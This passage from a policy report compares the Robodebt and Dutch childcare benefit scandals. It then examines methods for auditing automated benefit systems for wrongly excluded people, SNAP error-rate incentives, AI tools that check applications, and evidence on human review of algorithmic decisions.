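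In *Code and Consequences*, Gilman (2026) argues that individual hearings are vital but can't correct an error built into an automated system. Robodebt fits this general argument well, though Carney's reasoning did apply to everyone whose debt was based on averaging. No one had a duty to extend it to their cases.

Two Federal Court cases led the government to stop raising debts from averaged income alone, before a judge had ruled in either. Madeleine Masterton sued in February 2019, and five days later the department recalculated her debt. Deanna Amato sued in June. The government tried to avoid a ruling in both cases, but to defend them it had to ask its most senior legal adviser, the Solicitor-General, whether averaging was lawful. On 24 September 2019 he advised that it was not. The responsible minister, Stuart Robert, learned of the advice five weeks later and announced the change on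 19 November.

An outside law firm had already given Social Services draft advice on the same question in August 2018. The department paid the invoice, and the advice stayed in draft for more than a year.

### How Dutch parents came to owe everything back

The Dutch childcare benefit covers part of what working parents pay for childcare. The tax administration pays it in advance, based on the parents' estimate of their income and hours, and settles the account after the year ends.

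For years the Dutch tax administration applied the law as all-or-nothing. Suppose childcare costs a mother €12,000 a year and the benefit covers €10,000. She should pay the other €2,000 but can prove she paid only €1,800. Under a proportionate rule, she would be entitled to about €9,830, based on €11,800 of costs, and would repay roughly €170. Under the all-or-nothing rule, she would have to repay the full €10,000. Over several years, a missing receipt or an unpaid bill could leave a family owing tens of thousands of euros.

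One of the ways families came under suspicion was through a risk-scoring model that the Dutch tax administration used from 2013. Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) describes how the model was trained on past applications that officials had marked as correct or incorrect, then used to score new ones. Staff checked the applications with the highest scores but weren't told why those applications had scored high, so they couldn't notice when the reason was a bad one. Until 2018, one of the factors in the score was whether the applicant had Dutch nationality.

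Parents also lost benefits through group investigations, which needed no model. After a fraud involving Bulgarian gangs caused a political outcry in 2013, a special team began to investigate childcare agencies and treated all of an agency's customers as suspects. In 2014 it stopped the benefits of about 300 families who used one agency in Eindhoven, many of whom had a migrant background. They became the best-known group of victims. A good deal of the scandal therefore can't be blamed on an algorithm, and removing the model would have left both the group investigations and the all-or-nothing rule in place.

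A third decision made the debts much harder to manage. Parents could normally repay in instalments they could afford. If officials labelled their conduct "intent or gross negligence", they lost that right and had to repay the full sum, which the tax administration could take from their wages and other benefits. Officials often applied the label without evidence of intent. A paperwork error could therefore leave a family owing several years' benefit with no right to repay it gradually.

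### The warnings in the Netherlands

Starting in 2014, parents from the Eindhoven agency and their lawyer, Eva González Pérez, contested the decisions. The tax administration withheld relevant documents from them and from the courts. In March 2017 one of its lawyers, Sandra Palmen, wrote in a memo that it had treated these parents wrongly and should compensate them. Managers disregarded the memo, and the public learned of it only in 2020. In 2024 Palmen became the junior minister responsible for compensating the parents.

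The National Ombudsman reached much the same view in August 2017. His report covered 232 families and recommended that the tax administration apologise and compensate them. Unlike his Australian counterpart, who missed the error, he found the problem and described it clearly, but his recommendations were not binding. The tax administration promised better procedures but did not pay the compensation.

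Dutch parents generally lost their appeals, whereas Australian claimants could win cases that changed nothing for others. The Council of State, the highest court for such disputes, held for years that the law required full repayment. Lower courts that ruled more leniently risked being overturned, so most judges followed the strict interpretation, and each loss strengthened the case against the next family.

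Reporters at the newspaper *Trouw* and the broadcaster RTL Nieuws began to uncover the affair in 2018. Two members of parliament from different parties, Pieter Omtzigt and Renske Leijten, kept asking questions after ministers gave incomplete answers. In June 2019 the junior finance minister, Menno Snel, admitted that the Eindhoven parents had suffered an injustice. He resigned that December.

On 23 October 2019 the Council of State reversed its case law. It ruled that the tax administration could reduce the benefit in proportion to what parents had failed to pay, and had to consider whether full recovery was fair. The statute had not changed, so the earlier, harsher reading had been a choice. The Council later acknowledged that it had kept to that reading for too long.

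The Dutch data protection authority reported in July 2020, after the worst practices had ended and too late to protect the parents. It found that the tax administration's use of nationality in its risk model was unlawful and discriminatory, and in December 2021 it fined the administration €2.75 million.

A Dutch parliamentary committee questioned ministers and officials in November 2020 and published *Ongekend onrecht* ("Unprecedented injustice") a month later. It blamed ministers who wanted to be seen fighting fraud, officials who ignored warnings, a parliament that had passed a law that made no exceptions for hardship, and the administrative courts. The government resigned in January 2021. A second parliamentary inquiry, *Blind voor mens en recht* ("Blind to people and the law", 2024), concluded that something similar could happen again.

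### From warning to halt

| | Robodebt | Dutch childcare benefit |
|---|---|---|
| **First clear internal legal warning** | November 2014 | March 2017 |
| **Clear finding from outside the agency** | Tribunal, March 2017 | Ombudsman, August 2017 |
| **Main practice ended** | November 2019 | October 2019 |
| **Time from internal warning** | 5 years | 2 years 7 months |
| **Time from outside finding** | 2 years 8 months | 2 years 2 months |

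These delays depend on the starting point. The Australian tribunal had set aside some averaged debts in 2016. The Dutch parents began to object in 2014, and counting from then would make the Dutch delay about five years too. Whichever starting point is used, both governments had the essential information for more than two years before they acted.

The early warnings may have seemed less decisive at the time than they do in hindsight. Government lawyers raise doubts about many plans, most of which don't end in a royal commission. Since inquiries only examine disasters, they don't show how often a warning like Palmen's turns out to be mistaken. The delay is hardest to excuse where checking would have been easy. One finished legal opinion would have settled whether averaging was lawful, and the government needed less than two months to stop once it had the Solicitor-General's opinion.

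The events of these periods also show which safeguards had any effect. In Australia, press coverage led to a better website, and the Ombudsman's report prolonged the scheme. The government halted the scheme after lawsuits forced it to get legal advice that it could not leave in draft. In the Netherlands, reporters and members of parliament pressed for change, and a court changed the rule for everyone. Neither scheme ended because an agency noticed a pattern in the complaints it received.

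### Compensation that people have to register for

The Australian government expected Robodebt and related measures to save A$4.77 billion. The royal commission estimated that they saved A$406 million and cost A$971 million to run and wind up, a net loss of A$565 million. The government refunded what it had collected from debts based on averaged income and cancelled what was still unpaid.

A class action then led to two settlements. The first, approved in 2021, paid out about A$112 million. After the royal commission uncovered thousands of documents that their lawyers had never seen, the claimants returned to court, arguing that officials had known the scheme was unlawful or hadn't cared whether it was. In June 2026 a Federal Court judge approved a second settlement in *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)* (Beach, 2026), with up to A$475 million in compensation plus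 legal and administrative costs.

People who repaid a false debt can choose a fixed payment of A$1,750 without proving a loss. Those who never paid can get A$1,000 if they show the debt harmed them. Anyone can instead ask for an individual assessment, which allows up to A$50,000 for a psychiatric illness. People bereaved by a suicide connected to the scheme can claim for the first time. People who received a letter but never had an averaged debt get nothing.

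Unlike the first settlement, the second required people to register, and only about 116,000, or 34.4% of those covered, had done so. Beach thought the rate neither impressive nor troubling, and accepted that many of those who had not registered probably struggle with any kind of bureaucracy. The government already knows whom it wrongly charged and how much they paid. It needs to hear from them for the individual assessments, but it could have used its own records to make a fixed payment that requires no evidence. Money left over will go back to the government.

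Two-thirds of Robodebt's victims were eligible for the settlement but did not claim. Late registration closed in May 2026. According to Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement*, fixed payments were due between October 2026 and March 2027, and individual payments will start in mid-2028, almost nine years after income averaging ended.

The Dutch state has been more generous. It promised at least €30,000 to each parent it recognises as a victim, cancelled many of their debts and added payments for their children. Dutch parents also had to apply. Early official estimates put the number affected at about 26,000, but by 2025 nearly 70,000 had applied and the state had recognised more than 40,000 as victims. Many were still waiting for a decision on losses above €30,000. Reviewing each family's history has been so slow that, for some parents, seeking compensation has become a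 second long dispute with the government.

### What carries over to proactive matching

The income averaging that gave people false debts under Robodebt can also wrongly exclude them from benefits. The woman who earned A$26,000 by December and has had no income since could be affected both ways. A matching system that spreads her annual total evenly over the year would calculate her income as A$1,000 a fortnight, classify her as earning too much and never write to her. Australian employers now report pay to the tax office each time they pay staff, which would help an agency avoid both mistakes.

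The Dutch benefit resembles an automatic payment because the state paid first and checked later. The harm from a mistaken payment depended on the recovery rules. It would have been far smaller if the tax administration had reclaimed only the excess and let every family repay in instalments.

Banning all use of nationality data could prevent a matching system from checking eligibility, because some benefits legally depend on residence or immigration status. The Dutch model used nationality as a sign of dishonesty, which no eligibility rule required. An agency can distinguish these uses by asking which clause of the law each piece of data serves.

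The tribunal's experience suggests that when a system decides many cases the same way and one person wins a challenge, the agency should find out what caused the error and search its records for everyone else it affected. If Joan Pettit showed that a programmer had typed "parent" where the law covers all carers, and the agency corrected only her file, it would repeat what Human Services did with Carney's decision.

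The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) made 57 recommendations, including that agencies track important tribunal decisions and bring them to senior officials, and that the tribunal's successor publish those that affect policy. It also recommended a legal duty for officials to help the Ombudsman and a proper way for front-line staff to report problems. It proposed publishing the rules behind automated decisions, but asked the government only to "consider" a legal framework and a body to audit those decisions. The Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet's *Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* says the government, which counted 56 recommendations, accepted all of them in full or in principle. For the legal framework and the audit body, that commits the government to little more than considering them.

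Other features of the scandals don't apply to proactive matching. Both governments expected their systems to save money, and the pressure to deliver those savings explains much of the concealment. Proactive matching normally costs the government money, so officials have less reason to defend a bad match. They also have less reason to look for people the system misses, since the government saves a payment for each person missed.

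The greatest difference is whether the person receives a letter. Robodebt sent letters to hundreds of thousands of people. A letter that names a sum makes the recipient angry and gives a lawyer or reporter evidence to use. Carney's rulings, the newspaper stories and both Federal Court cases all began with one. Even so, the scheme ran for more than four years. People whom a matching system passes over usually get no letter, so a fault that excluded as many people as Robodebt accused could go on much longer without anyone outside the agency noticing.

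## Audits that look for excluded people without waiting for complaints

To find people whom a matching system has passed over, an agency has to look among those the system didn't select. Some measures, such as South Korea's support rate, leave these people out. The agency can check a random sample of them, test the system with invented households, read the rules and code, or compare its figures over time and with other organisations' lists.

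### Checking a random sample

Suppose a system leaves one million people unselected and 2% of them, or 20,000, are eligible. The agency doesn't know this, so it picks 2,000 of them at random, and its staff check each person's circumstances as carefully as they would an applicant's. The staff should find about 40 eligible people, or 2% of the sample, from which the agency can estimate that about 20,000 of the million are eligible.

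Another random sample would contain a few more or a few fewer missed people. The standard error of a share p in a sample of n people is √(p(1 − p)/n), here √(0.02 × 0.98/2,000), or about 0.31 percentage points. The 95% margin of error is 1.96 times that, or about 0.6 points, so the agency can put the share between 1.4% and 2.6%, and the number of people it missed between roughly 14,000 and 26,000. If it had correctly selected another 80,000 people, its exclusion rate would be between 15% and 25%. In a country ten times the size, 2,000 checks would give the same margin in percentage points. Halving the margin would take four times as many checks.

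If each check costs €50, the sample costs €100,000, or €2,500 for each eligible person it finds. That is more than Joan Pettit would get in a year at €40 a week. Random checks are therefore a poor way to reach people, but they are worth the money because they reveal why people are excluded. If 15 of the 40 people found are carers who aren't parents, the same coding mistake has probably excluded about 7,500 people, and correcting one line of the program could reach all of them.

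A sample of this size gives little information about small groups. A group that makes up 5% of it contributes only 100 people. If 2% of them are eligible, the staff should expect to find two, and there is a 13% chance that they find none. Even if 6% were eligible, three times the average, the staff would find about six, a count compatible with a true share anywhere from 2% to 13%.

The agency can fix this by oversampling the group. Suppose it checks 1,000 of the group's 50,000 members and 1,000 of the other 950,000 people, and finds 60 eligible people in the group and 18 outside it. Each group member in the sample represents 50 people and each of the others represents 950, so the estimated total is 60 × 50 + 18 × 950, or 20,100. Without these weights, the estimate would be 39,000, because 78 of the 2,000 people checked were eligible. The range for the share of group members who are eligible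 is now 4.5% to 7.5%, which is clearly above average, but the range for the total widens to between 12,000 and 28,000.

These ranges account only for random sampling error. If half of the eligible people in the original sample cooperate, but 70% of the others do, the staff will find 20 eligible people among 1,392 and estimate the total at about 14,000, which is too low. Repeated visits would reduce this bias. People who appear in no database can be sampled only if the agency also visits randomly chosen addresses. The staff should also work without seeing the system's decision, since officials in Telangana had to justify their conclusions only when they disagreed with the software.

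American states already check decisions to refuse, stop or suspend SNAP. In the 2023 fiscal year, 17% of these decisions were inaccurate, according to the US Department of Agriculture's page *SNAP Case and Procedural Error Rates*. These checks don't cover people who never applied.

### Testing with invented households

An auditor can find some errors without contacting anyone. Escher and Banovic (2020), in *Exposing Error in Poverty Management Technology*, tested "Do I Qualify?", a Pennsylvania government website that tells people which of five benefits they are likely to get. If the website wrongly tells someone that she doesn't qualify, she may never apply, and because its answer isn't an official decision, it leaves no paper trail. Their audit had four steps:

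1. They built realistic test households from census survey data, using statistical models to fill in facts that the survey lacked, such as savings.
2. A script typed each household's details into the website and recorded the answers.
3. A researcher with degrees in law and computer science turned the benefit rules, which were spread over hundreds of pages, into a program that gave the correct answer for each household.
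4. They compared the two sets of answers and looked for what the mistakes had in common.

The audit tested 68,983 households at an average of 11.5 seconds each, so the run took about nine days at most. The main expense in such an audit is probably coding the rules, which someone has to update whenever the law changes.

The website showed every household as ineligible for subsidised child care, although at least 3,198 of them qualified. It also showed grandparents raising grandchildren as ineligible for cash assistance. The rules allow these families to claim for the child alone, whatever the grandparents earn, but the website didn't seem to include that provision.

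For SNAP, the website missed between 2% and 22% of eligible households. The range is wide because the website had no questions about many of the expenses that the full rules deduct from income, so Escher and Banovic coded one strict and one generous version of the rules. One clear cause was that the website counted the wages of children still at school, which the law excludes from income. It rejected a family of four in which the parents earned $39,000, under the limit of $41,200, because their 16-year-old son earned $5,000. When a researcher changed the son's income to zero, the family qualified.

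The website did much better on free and reduced-price school meals, missing only 0.6% of eligible households. Most of those households had foster children, who qualify automatically, but the website had no question about them. About 22% of the households it approved were not eligible, including one with an income of $828,500.

The same method can test whether one characteristic affects a decision. The website asked women applying for cash assistance whether they had had an operation that prevents pregnancy. Escher and Banovic entered each of 9,074 households twice, changing only that answer, and got identical results. The question was intrusive and served no purpose, but it didn't exclude anyone.

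Invented households, like the simulated claimants in tests of language models, make none of the mistakes that real people do. The audit also didn't measure how many people gave up after a wrong answer. Because the test households mirrored the population, they included few families of rare kinds. Only sixteen of the families that the website wrongly rejected for school meals had foster children. An auditor worried about a particular kind of household should include more households of that kind.

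Outsiders could test the Pennsylvania website because anyone can fill in its form. A proactive system reads government records instead, so the agency would have to put invented records into a copy of the system. For example, the agency could create records for a fictional grandmother whose grandchild's school lists her under an old married name, then check whether the software links her to the child. This would test the record linkage as well as the eligibility rules.

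### Reading the rules and the code

Escher and Banovic asked for the website's source code, but the state refused. They point out that an auditor with the code could check the rules line by line and run trillions of test cases.

In Spain, the non-profit Civio won access in court to the source code of BOSCO, software owned by the ministry for the ecological transition. BOSCO checks whether applicants for a discount on their electricity bills count as "vulnerable" or "severely vulnerable" consumers, and configuration errors in it had affected thousands of vulnerable people. Civio had asked for the code so that it could compare the program with the law, but the government refused, citing intellectual property among its reasons, according to Civio's *Transparency of public-sector algorithms at stake* (2025).

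On 11 September 2025 Spain's Supreme Court ruled that the ministry must hand over the code (Tribunal Supremo, *Sentencia núm. 1119/2025*, 2025). The court weighed the public's interest in access against the legal grounds for withholding information. It treated access to public information as a constitutional right that people can enforce against the state, as well as a principle that should guide officials. Civio's *Towards transparency of automated decisions* argues that nobody can audit such systems or identify their errors without transparency. The case shows that outsiders can win access, but no audit of the released code appears to have been published yet.

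Officials may need the access as much as campaigners do. Kevin De Liban, a lawyer, successfully sued Arkansas over an algorithm that had cut home care hours for thousands of people on Medicaid. He found that for more than a year and a half, nobody on the state's staff could explain how it worked, Axios reports, and he eventually figured it out himself.

Once an auditor has the code, reading it takes little work and can reveal a mistake before the system has harmed anyone. It would reveal the miscoded rule that excluded Joan, but not her outdated tax return or mismatched surname, because those errors are in the data. An auditor can also learn little about a predictive model from its code, and would have to test the model on people whose circumstances are known.

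### Watching for sudden falls and comparing lists

An agency can also count approvals, refusals and removals by group and area every month, and investigate any sharp change. This takes little extra work if the agency already records which groups people belong to. A count of removals by age, for instance, might have exposed the 2023 Medicaid error sooner, because many of the people it affected were children.

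A fall in approvals is easier to spot in a large group. If an office approves about 400 people a month, chance alone will usually keep the number between 360 and 440, so a month with 300 approvals needs an explanation. A group that averages 20 approvals a month will drop to 12 or fewer by chance about once every two years. An agency that watches 200 such groups and investigates every drop to 12 or fewer would get about eight false alarms a month. The agency would do better to combine several months of data, or to investigate only when approvals in neighbouring areas haven't fallen too.

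The agency also needs a forecast to compare actual results with. De Liban found that Arkansas had not projected how large its home care cuts would be. A forecast matters most when the law is changing. By December 2026, 5.7 million Americans, including 2 million children, had lost SNAP since Congress cut the programme in 2025, according to an estimate by the Center on Budget and Policy Priorities quoted in Times Republican's *Farm bill deal would delay increased state cost-share for nutrition assistance* (2026). The new law was meant to remove some people, so the total doesn't show how many were still eligible. But children have no work requirement of their own to fail, so they are a good group to check first.

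Comparing areas can reveal problems that have never caused a sudden fall in the number of recipients. CostedeOportunidad's *El bono social eléctrico* compares Spain's regions to find where the electricity discount fails to reach households entitled to it. It reports that more than half of entitled households nationwide don't get the discount. Errors in BOSCO, the software that checks applications, can't account for most of this gap if the missing households never applied.

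To find groups that a system has excluded everywhere and from the start, the agency needs a list of people that it didn't create. Suppose a food bank's clients agree to have their eligibility checked, and 300 of them qualify for the benefit, but the system selected only 180. The system missed 120 eligible people, or 40%, and staff can ask them about their circumstances and look for a common cause.

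That 40% is higher than the exclusion rate for the whole population because people who go without a benefit are more likely to need a food bank. At a 40% rate, the agency in the earlier example, which correctly selected 80,000 people, would have missed about 53,000 instead of 20,000. Patients at a health clinic might be more typical, though the clinic would miss people who avoid doctors. Both organisations also have to protect their clients' trust, and some clients will not want a government agency to see their names.

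| Method | Main cost | Does it show how many people the system misses? | What it is likely to overlook |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Random checks** | Staff time for each person | Yes, within a margin | People on no list, and small groups without oversampling |
| **Invented households** | Coding the rules and keeping them current | Only as a share of test households | Errors in real records |
| **Reading the code** | Getting access, then expert time | No | Bad data and what a model has learned |
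| **Watching for falls** | Little, if the counts exist | No | Exclusion that was there from the start |
| **Comparing lists** | Consent and data sharing | Only among people on the other list | People on neither list |

An agency can read the code and test the system on invented households before launch. Once the system is running, only random checks give a figure the agency could set a target for.

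### Which errors American states will pay for

An audit changes little if the agency has no reason to act on it. In SNAP, the federal government measures errors in both payments and refusals, but plans to charge states only for payment errors.

The payment error rate comes from a random sample of households that receive SNAP. State auditors review each file, interview the household again and work out the correct benefit. They check about 50,000 cases a year, and federal staff recheck about half of them, according to FOX 5 Atlanta's *SNAP*. The rate is the sum of overpayments and underpayments divided by all benefits paid. Small errors don't count, and the cut-off for the 2026 fiscal year was $58, according to USDA's *Supplemental Nutrition Assistance Program (SNAP)* (2025).

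The national rate was 10.93% in fiscal 2024, as USDA (2025) reported, and 10.62% in fiscal 2025, or $10.1 billion, as USDA (2026) reported. (American fiscal years end in September.)

A separate measure, the case and procedural error rate, covers households that a state refused, removed or suspended. A case counts as an error if the decision was wrong, or if the state broke procedural rules or sent a late or unclear notice. The rate rose from 23% in fiscal 2016 to 44.5% in 2023. In 2024, the latest year available, it was 43.81%, ranging by state from 7.07% in South Dakota to 82.30% in Georgia, according to USDA's *Supplemental Nutrition Assistance Program* (2025).

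The 44% therefore greatly overstates how often states wrongly turn people away. The 2023 rate of inaccurate decisions, 17%, is a better guide, though still a rough one, because a family refused for the wrong reason may be ineligible for another. States also sent no notice in 7% of cases that year, and 15% of notices were not specific, clear or understandable.

From October 2027, a state with a payment error rate of 6% or more must pay 5%, 10% or 15% of its SNAP benefits, depending on how high the rate is. Until now the federal government has paid the full cost of benefits. In fiscal 2025 all but 10 states had rates above 6%, according to Grocery Dive. The calculation does not include the case and procedural error rate.

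States will therefore pay for errors in benefit amounts, but not for wrongly denying benefits. Underpaying a family by $60 a month raises the payment error rate, but wrongly denying that family all benefits doesn't, even though the family loses far more.

A hypothetical state pays $1 billion a year in benefits, with $62 million in payment errors. Its error rate is 6.2%, so it owes at least $50 million. It then demands more documents from people with irregular earnings, whose benefits are the hardest to calculate. Eligible families who were receiving $20 million drop out, which removes $5 million of the errors. The error rate falls to 5.8% ($57 million of $980 million), and the state owes nothing. It has saved $50 million without calculating anyone's benefit more accurately, and the families have lost up to $20 million.

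States that do have to share the cost have a second incentive, because they save 5% to 15% of a family's benefit whenever they turn the family away. Chohlas-Wood (2026), in *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI*, points to TANF as a precedent. States have long paid part of TANF's costs, and over time they moved money elsewhere and fewer eligible families got cash.

So far, states don't appear to have achieved low payment error rates by wrongly refusing people. The five places with the highest payment error rates in fiscal 2024 (Alaska, the District of Columbia, Georgia, Florida and New Mexico) had case and procedural error rates of 54% to 82%. South Dakota, Idaho, Wisconsin and Wyoming, which had some of the lowest payment error rates, had case and procedural error rates of 7% to 26%. Good administration probably reduces both kinds of error. But these figures predate the new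 law and cover only places with very high or very low payment error rates.

A state can look good when judged on one measure alone, as Iowa does. Its health and human services department celebrated a payment error rate below 6% in fiscal 2025, which spares the state from sharing costs in fiscal 2028 (Iowa HHS, 2026). Iowa's case and procedural error rate in fiscal 2024 was 45.70%, slightly worse than the national average. New Mexico set fiscal 2025 targets for both measures: a payment error rate of 6% or lower and a case and procedural error rate of 1%, according to the New Mexico Health Care Authority's *Federal Fiscal Year 2025 Quality Control Review Findings*. Its case and procedural error rate in 2024 was 53.56%.

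In December 2026, the leaders of the agriculture committees in Congress agreed on a draft farm bill that would delay the cost sharing until fiscal 2030, but Congress had not yet passed it. Turman (2026), in *States Are Working to Reduce SNAP Payment Errors*, opposes a delay, arguing that it would let states with many errors keep billing federal taxpayers for them. Center on Budget and Policy Priorities' *Congressional Delay of SNAP Cost Shift Urgently Needed to Protect Food Assistance* supports a delay and warns that a state could otherwise leave SNAP altogether. It also notes that the existing law gives states with particularly high error rates up to two extra years, which favours them over states that make fewer mistakes. A delay would postpone these incentives without changing which errors count.

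### AI that checks applications before payment

States under this pressure are buying software to catch errors before paying benefits. Experienced staff can recheck applications at that stage, but no state has enough staff to recheck them all. Chohlas-Wood simulated three ways of choosing what to check. The first uses a risk model to rank cases by how likely they are to contain an error, which staff must then find. The second uses a language model to read the file and flag a specific discrepancy, such as a wage that doesn't match the payslip. The third combines the two.

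The simulation used federal records for fiscal 2024. It assumed that staff searching without a flag need 10 minutes for each part of a case and have a 50% chance of correcting the errors there. With a flag, they need 5 minutes and correct a real error 80% of the time. It also assumed that the language model flags 80% of the errors visible in the file and that one flag in five is a false alarm. The model couldn't detect income that the applicant had never mentioned.

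In these records, 27 states (counting Washington, DC) started at 6% or above. The combined approach brought 26 of them below that threshold, the risk model alone brought 25, and the language model alone brought 19. Among states where the risk model could reach the target both alone and combined with AI flags, using it alone took about seven times as much staff time in the typical state.

Much of that advantage follows from the assumptions, under which staff following flags correct an error about every 8 minutes. Without flags, they correct one every 100 minutes if one in five of the parts they search contains an error. Chohlas-Wood varied the assumptions widely and the combined approach stayed cheaper in most states, but nobody has yet shown that a language model can read real SNAP files this well. The estimates also exclude the cost of building the system.

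For wrongful exclusion, the sample is a bigger limitation. The public records contain only eligible households that were receiving SNAP. They leave out everyone a state refused, as well as recipients who turned out to be ineligible, which is partly why fewer states start above 6% than in the official figures. The simulation can show the gain when a review corrects a family's underpayment, but not the harm when a false flag leads to a request for payslips that another family can't supply, and that family loses its benefit. The risk is realistic, since states got the request for verification wrong in 17% of the cases that federal figures cover for 2023. Chohlas-Wood says the simulation doesn't establish whether such tools would reduce wrongful denials, and recommends that trials also measure delays and paperwork.

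The states using these tools have published little evidence that would settle the matter. Michigan's assistant, MiCARA, reviewed 17,500 cases in three months and identified $150,000 in potential errors, or less than $9 per case reviewed (Blake, *SNAP Benefits Face an AI Shift*). The state hasn't disclosed how often MiCARA flags a case wrongly. Michigan has a strong reason to use the tool, because it could owe about $300 million in fiscal 2028 (McClallen, *Michigan spends $37.5M to lower SNAP payment error rate*, 2026). The American Civil Liberties Union's Michigan branch has asked for evidence that the system works, particularly on complicated applications and those from people whose first language isn't English (Michigan Public, *ACLU of Michigan questions use of AI in assessing SNAP payments*, 2026).

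Nevada spent about $1 million on software that gives each case a risk score. The supplier reported that the software helped staff find $130,000 a month in overpayments during its first two months, and the state says it hasn't caused any wrongful denials or delays. West Virginia has bought the same product and expects it to be fully working by early 2027. Florida has set aside $4 million for machine learning, which seven members of Congress called relatively unproven.

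Michigan or Nevada could test for wrongful denials with a fairly small sample. If 17% of denials are wrong when the software raised no flag and 25% are wrong when it did, reviewers who rechecked 400 denials of each kind would have about an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

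## Appeals, human review and the legal right to a decision

Auditors can look for missed people before anyone complains, but most legal remedies begin with a complaint. To appeal, a person needs a decision, notice of it, the reasons for it, enough time to respond, evidence she can obtain, and a reviewer who can look beyond the original data. A refused applicant usually gets most of these, but Joan Pettit, whom the system in the invented example never selected, has none.

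| What an appeal needs | Someone the agency refused | Someone the system did not select |
|---|---|---|
| **A decision** | The refusal | Usually none, because the agency did nothing |
| **Notice** | A letter | Silence |
| **Reasons** | The condition she failed, perhaps vaguely worded | Perhaps a score or a failed match that nobody sends her |
| **Time** | A deadline that runs from the letter | No deadline, while the unpaid weeks add up |
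| **Evidence** | Documents that answer the stated reason | No way to know which record to correct |
| **A reviewer** | Another official, then a tribunal | Nobody with a case to open |

Joan can get a decision by applying, but first she has to know that the benefit exists. If she is refused, any appeal would be about that refusal. Unless the law requires payment from the date she first qualified, winning would not recover what she lost while the system failed to identify her.

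The last two items matter as much as the first four. South African grant applicants received a decision and had time to appeal, but the appeal only repeated the original data checks.

### How many people appeal, and how many win

Personal Independence Payment (PIP) is a British disability benefit that doesn't depend on income. Claimants who disagree with a decision must ask the Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) to reconsider it before they can appeal to an independent tribunal. According to DWP's *Personal Independence Payment official statistics to April 2026*, 34% of completed reconsiderations of a first decision led to an appeal. DWP conceded 19% of those appeals before the hearing, and tribunals overturned 3% of all first decisions.

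That 3% is a share of all first decisions, including awards that nobody wanted to challenge. Claimants have won roughly two-thirds of PIP appeals at hearings in recent years, which implies that tribunals hear about 4.5% of decisions. Including appeals that the department conceded raises the share appealed to about 6%, or slightly more with withdrawn appeals. Around half of assessed claims end in refusal, so even if every appeal came from someone with no award, about nine in ten refusals were never appealed.

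People already on PIP do better once they appeal. When the department reviewed existing awards between 2021 and 2025, it conceded 45% of the resulting appeals before a hearing. Conceding gets the claimant her money sooner but leaves no ruling for others to use.

The share of decisions overturned can also fall while refusals rise. Tribunals overturned 5% of first decisions made between April 2013 and March 2021, according to DWP's *Personal Independence Payment statistics to July 2021*. The fall to 3% could mean that decisions improved, but fewer reconsiderations now lead to appeals, the department concedes more of those appeals, and some recent cases won't have reached a hearing. Meanwhile, Benefits and Work's *PIP assessments continue to get tougher* reports that 44% of assessed new claims succeeded in the quarter to April 2026, down from 50% a year earlier. It is too early to tell from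 appeals whether the extra refusals were right.

In the American Medicare Advantage scheme, private insurers provide publicly funded health cover, mostly to older people, and often have to approve a treatment in advance. KFF found that these insurers wholly or partly refused 3.2 million requests in 2023. Patients and doctors appealed against 11.7% of the refusals, and 81.7% of those appeals at least partly succeeded.

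### Why the winners don't represent everyone refused

Of every 1,000 refusals, about 117 led to an appeal, of which 96 succeeded and 21 failed. The success rate of about 80% does not show that insurers were wrong in 80% of all refusals, because the other 883 went unchallenged. Even if every appeal reached the right answer, the number of wrong refusals could be anything from 96, if all 883 were correct, to 979, if all 883 were mistaken.

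The table shows two invented sets of 1,000 refusals that would produce almost the same published figures.

| | Wrong refusals | Appeals against them | Correct refusals | Appeals against them | Overturn rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **People know when they have a good case** | 300 | 90 (30%) | 700 | 21 (3%) | 81% |
| **Appealing has little to do with the merits** | 800 | 90 (11%) | 200 | 21 (11%) | 81% |

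In both cases 111 people appeal and 90 win, but the true error rate is 30% in one and 80% in the other. To distinguish the two cases, an agency would have to recheck a random sample of refusals that nobody appealed, because more appeals statistics of the same kind would not help.

A successful appeal also doesn't always mean that the first decision was careless. The patient's doctor may have sent a document that the insurer hadn't seen when it first decided. For the patient, the refusal was still wrongful, but the remedy is to ask for the document earlier rather than retrain whoever refused.

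The people who appeal are unlikely to be typical. Someone with an adviser and a clear letter from her doctor can appeal more easily than someone who is too ill to open the post. If illness both strengthens a claim and makes appealing harder, some of the worst errors will be among the 883 who did not appeal. Appeal figures are even less informative about people whom a matching system never selected, because the system could miss a quarter of eligible families without any of them appealing.

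### Whether human reviewers catch the errors

Many governments promise that a person will check the software's recommendations. Ben Green's *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (2022) examined 41 policies that contain such a promise. He concluded that people mostly can't do the required checking. He also argued that the promise makes a faulty system look safe enough to adopt and lets the agency blame the reviewer when the system fails. Green proposed that agencies show, before using an algorithm, that it suits the decision and that evidence supports the planned form of oversight.

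Two studies from 2025 mostly support his doubts. The European Commission's Joint Research Centre ran an experiment with about 1,400 hiring and banking professionals in Italy and Germany. They were as likely to follow advice from a discriminatory program as from one designed to be fair, so their oversight didn't remove the discrimination. In interviews, participants put their company's interests ahead of fairness.

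*Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2025) analysed a trial in a Wisconsin court that randomly determined whether a judge saw a risk score for each arrested person. The score didn't measurably improve the judge's decisions about cash bail. Letting the algorithm decide alone would have produced worse decisions, so the findings support keeping the judge but not relying on the score.

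In Dutch experiments published in 2022, which did not involve benefits decisions, members of the public followed advice more readily when it matched ethnic stereotypes, whether it came from an algorithm or a human expert. The researchers did not find this pattern when they repeated the test on civil servants just after the childcare benefits scandal. They suspected that the scandal had made officials more careful, an effect that may not last.

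The timing of advice also seems to matter. *Rethinking the Loop* (Quay-de la Vallee and De Liban, 2025) cites an experiment in which wrong advice misled people less if they saw it only after making their own judgement. An agency could easily copy this, but staff would have to read every file before looking at the recommendation.

*Rethinking the Loop*, a report on public benefits published by the American non-profit Center for Democracy & Technology, warns that officials who hear appeals often defer to the software too. Sometimes they have little choice, because the software has replaced the criteria they would once have used to reach a different decision.

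The paper recommends that agencies state whether staff can overrule a result completely or only adjust it by a set margin. If staff suddenly overrule the system less often, managers should find out why. If a system keeps underestimating the care that people with cerebral palsy need, someone senior should fix the system instead of leaving caseworkers to correct each result. These proposals draw on a workshop and earlier research, and Quay-de la Vallee and De Liban acknowledge that existing studies don't establish which kinds of oversight work in benefit offices.

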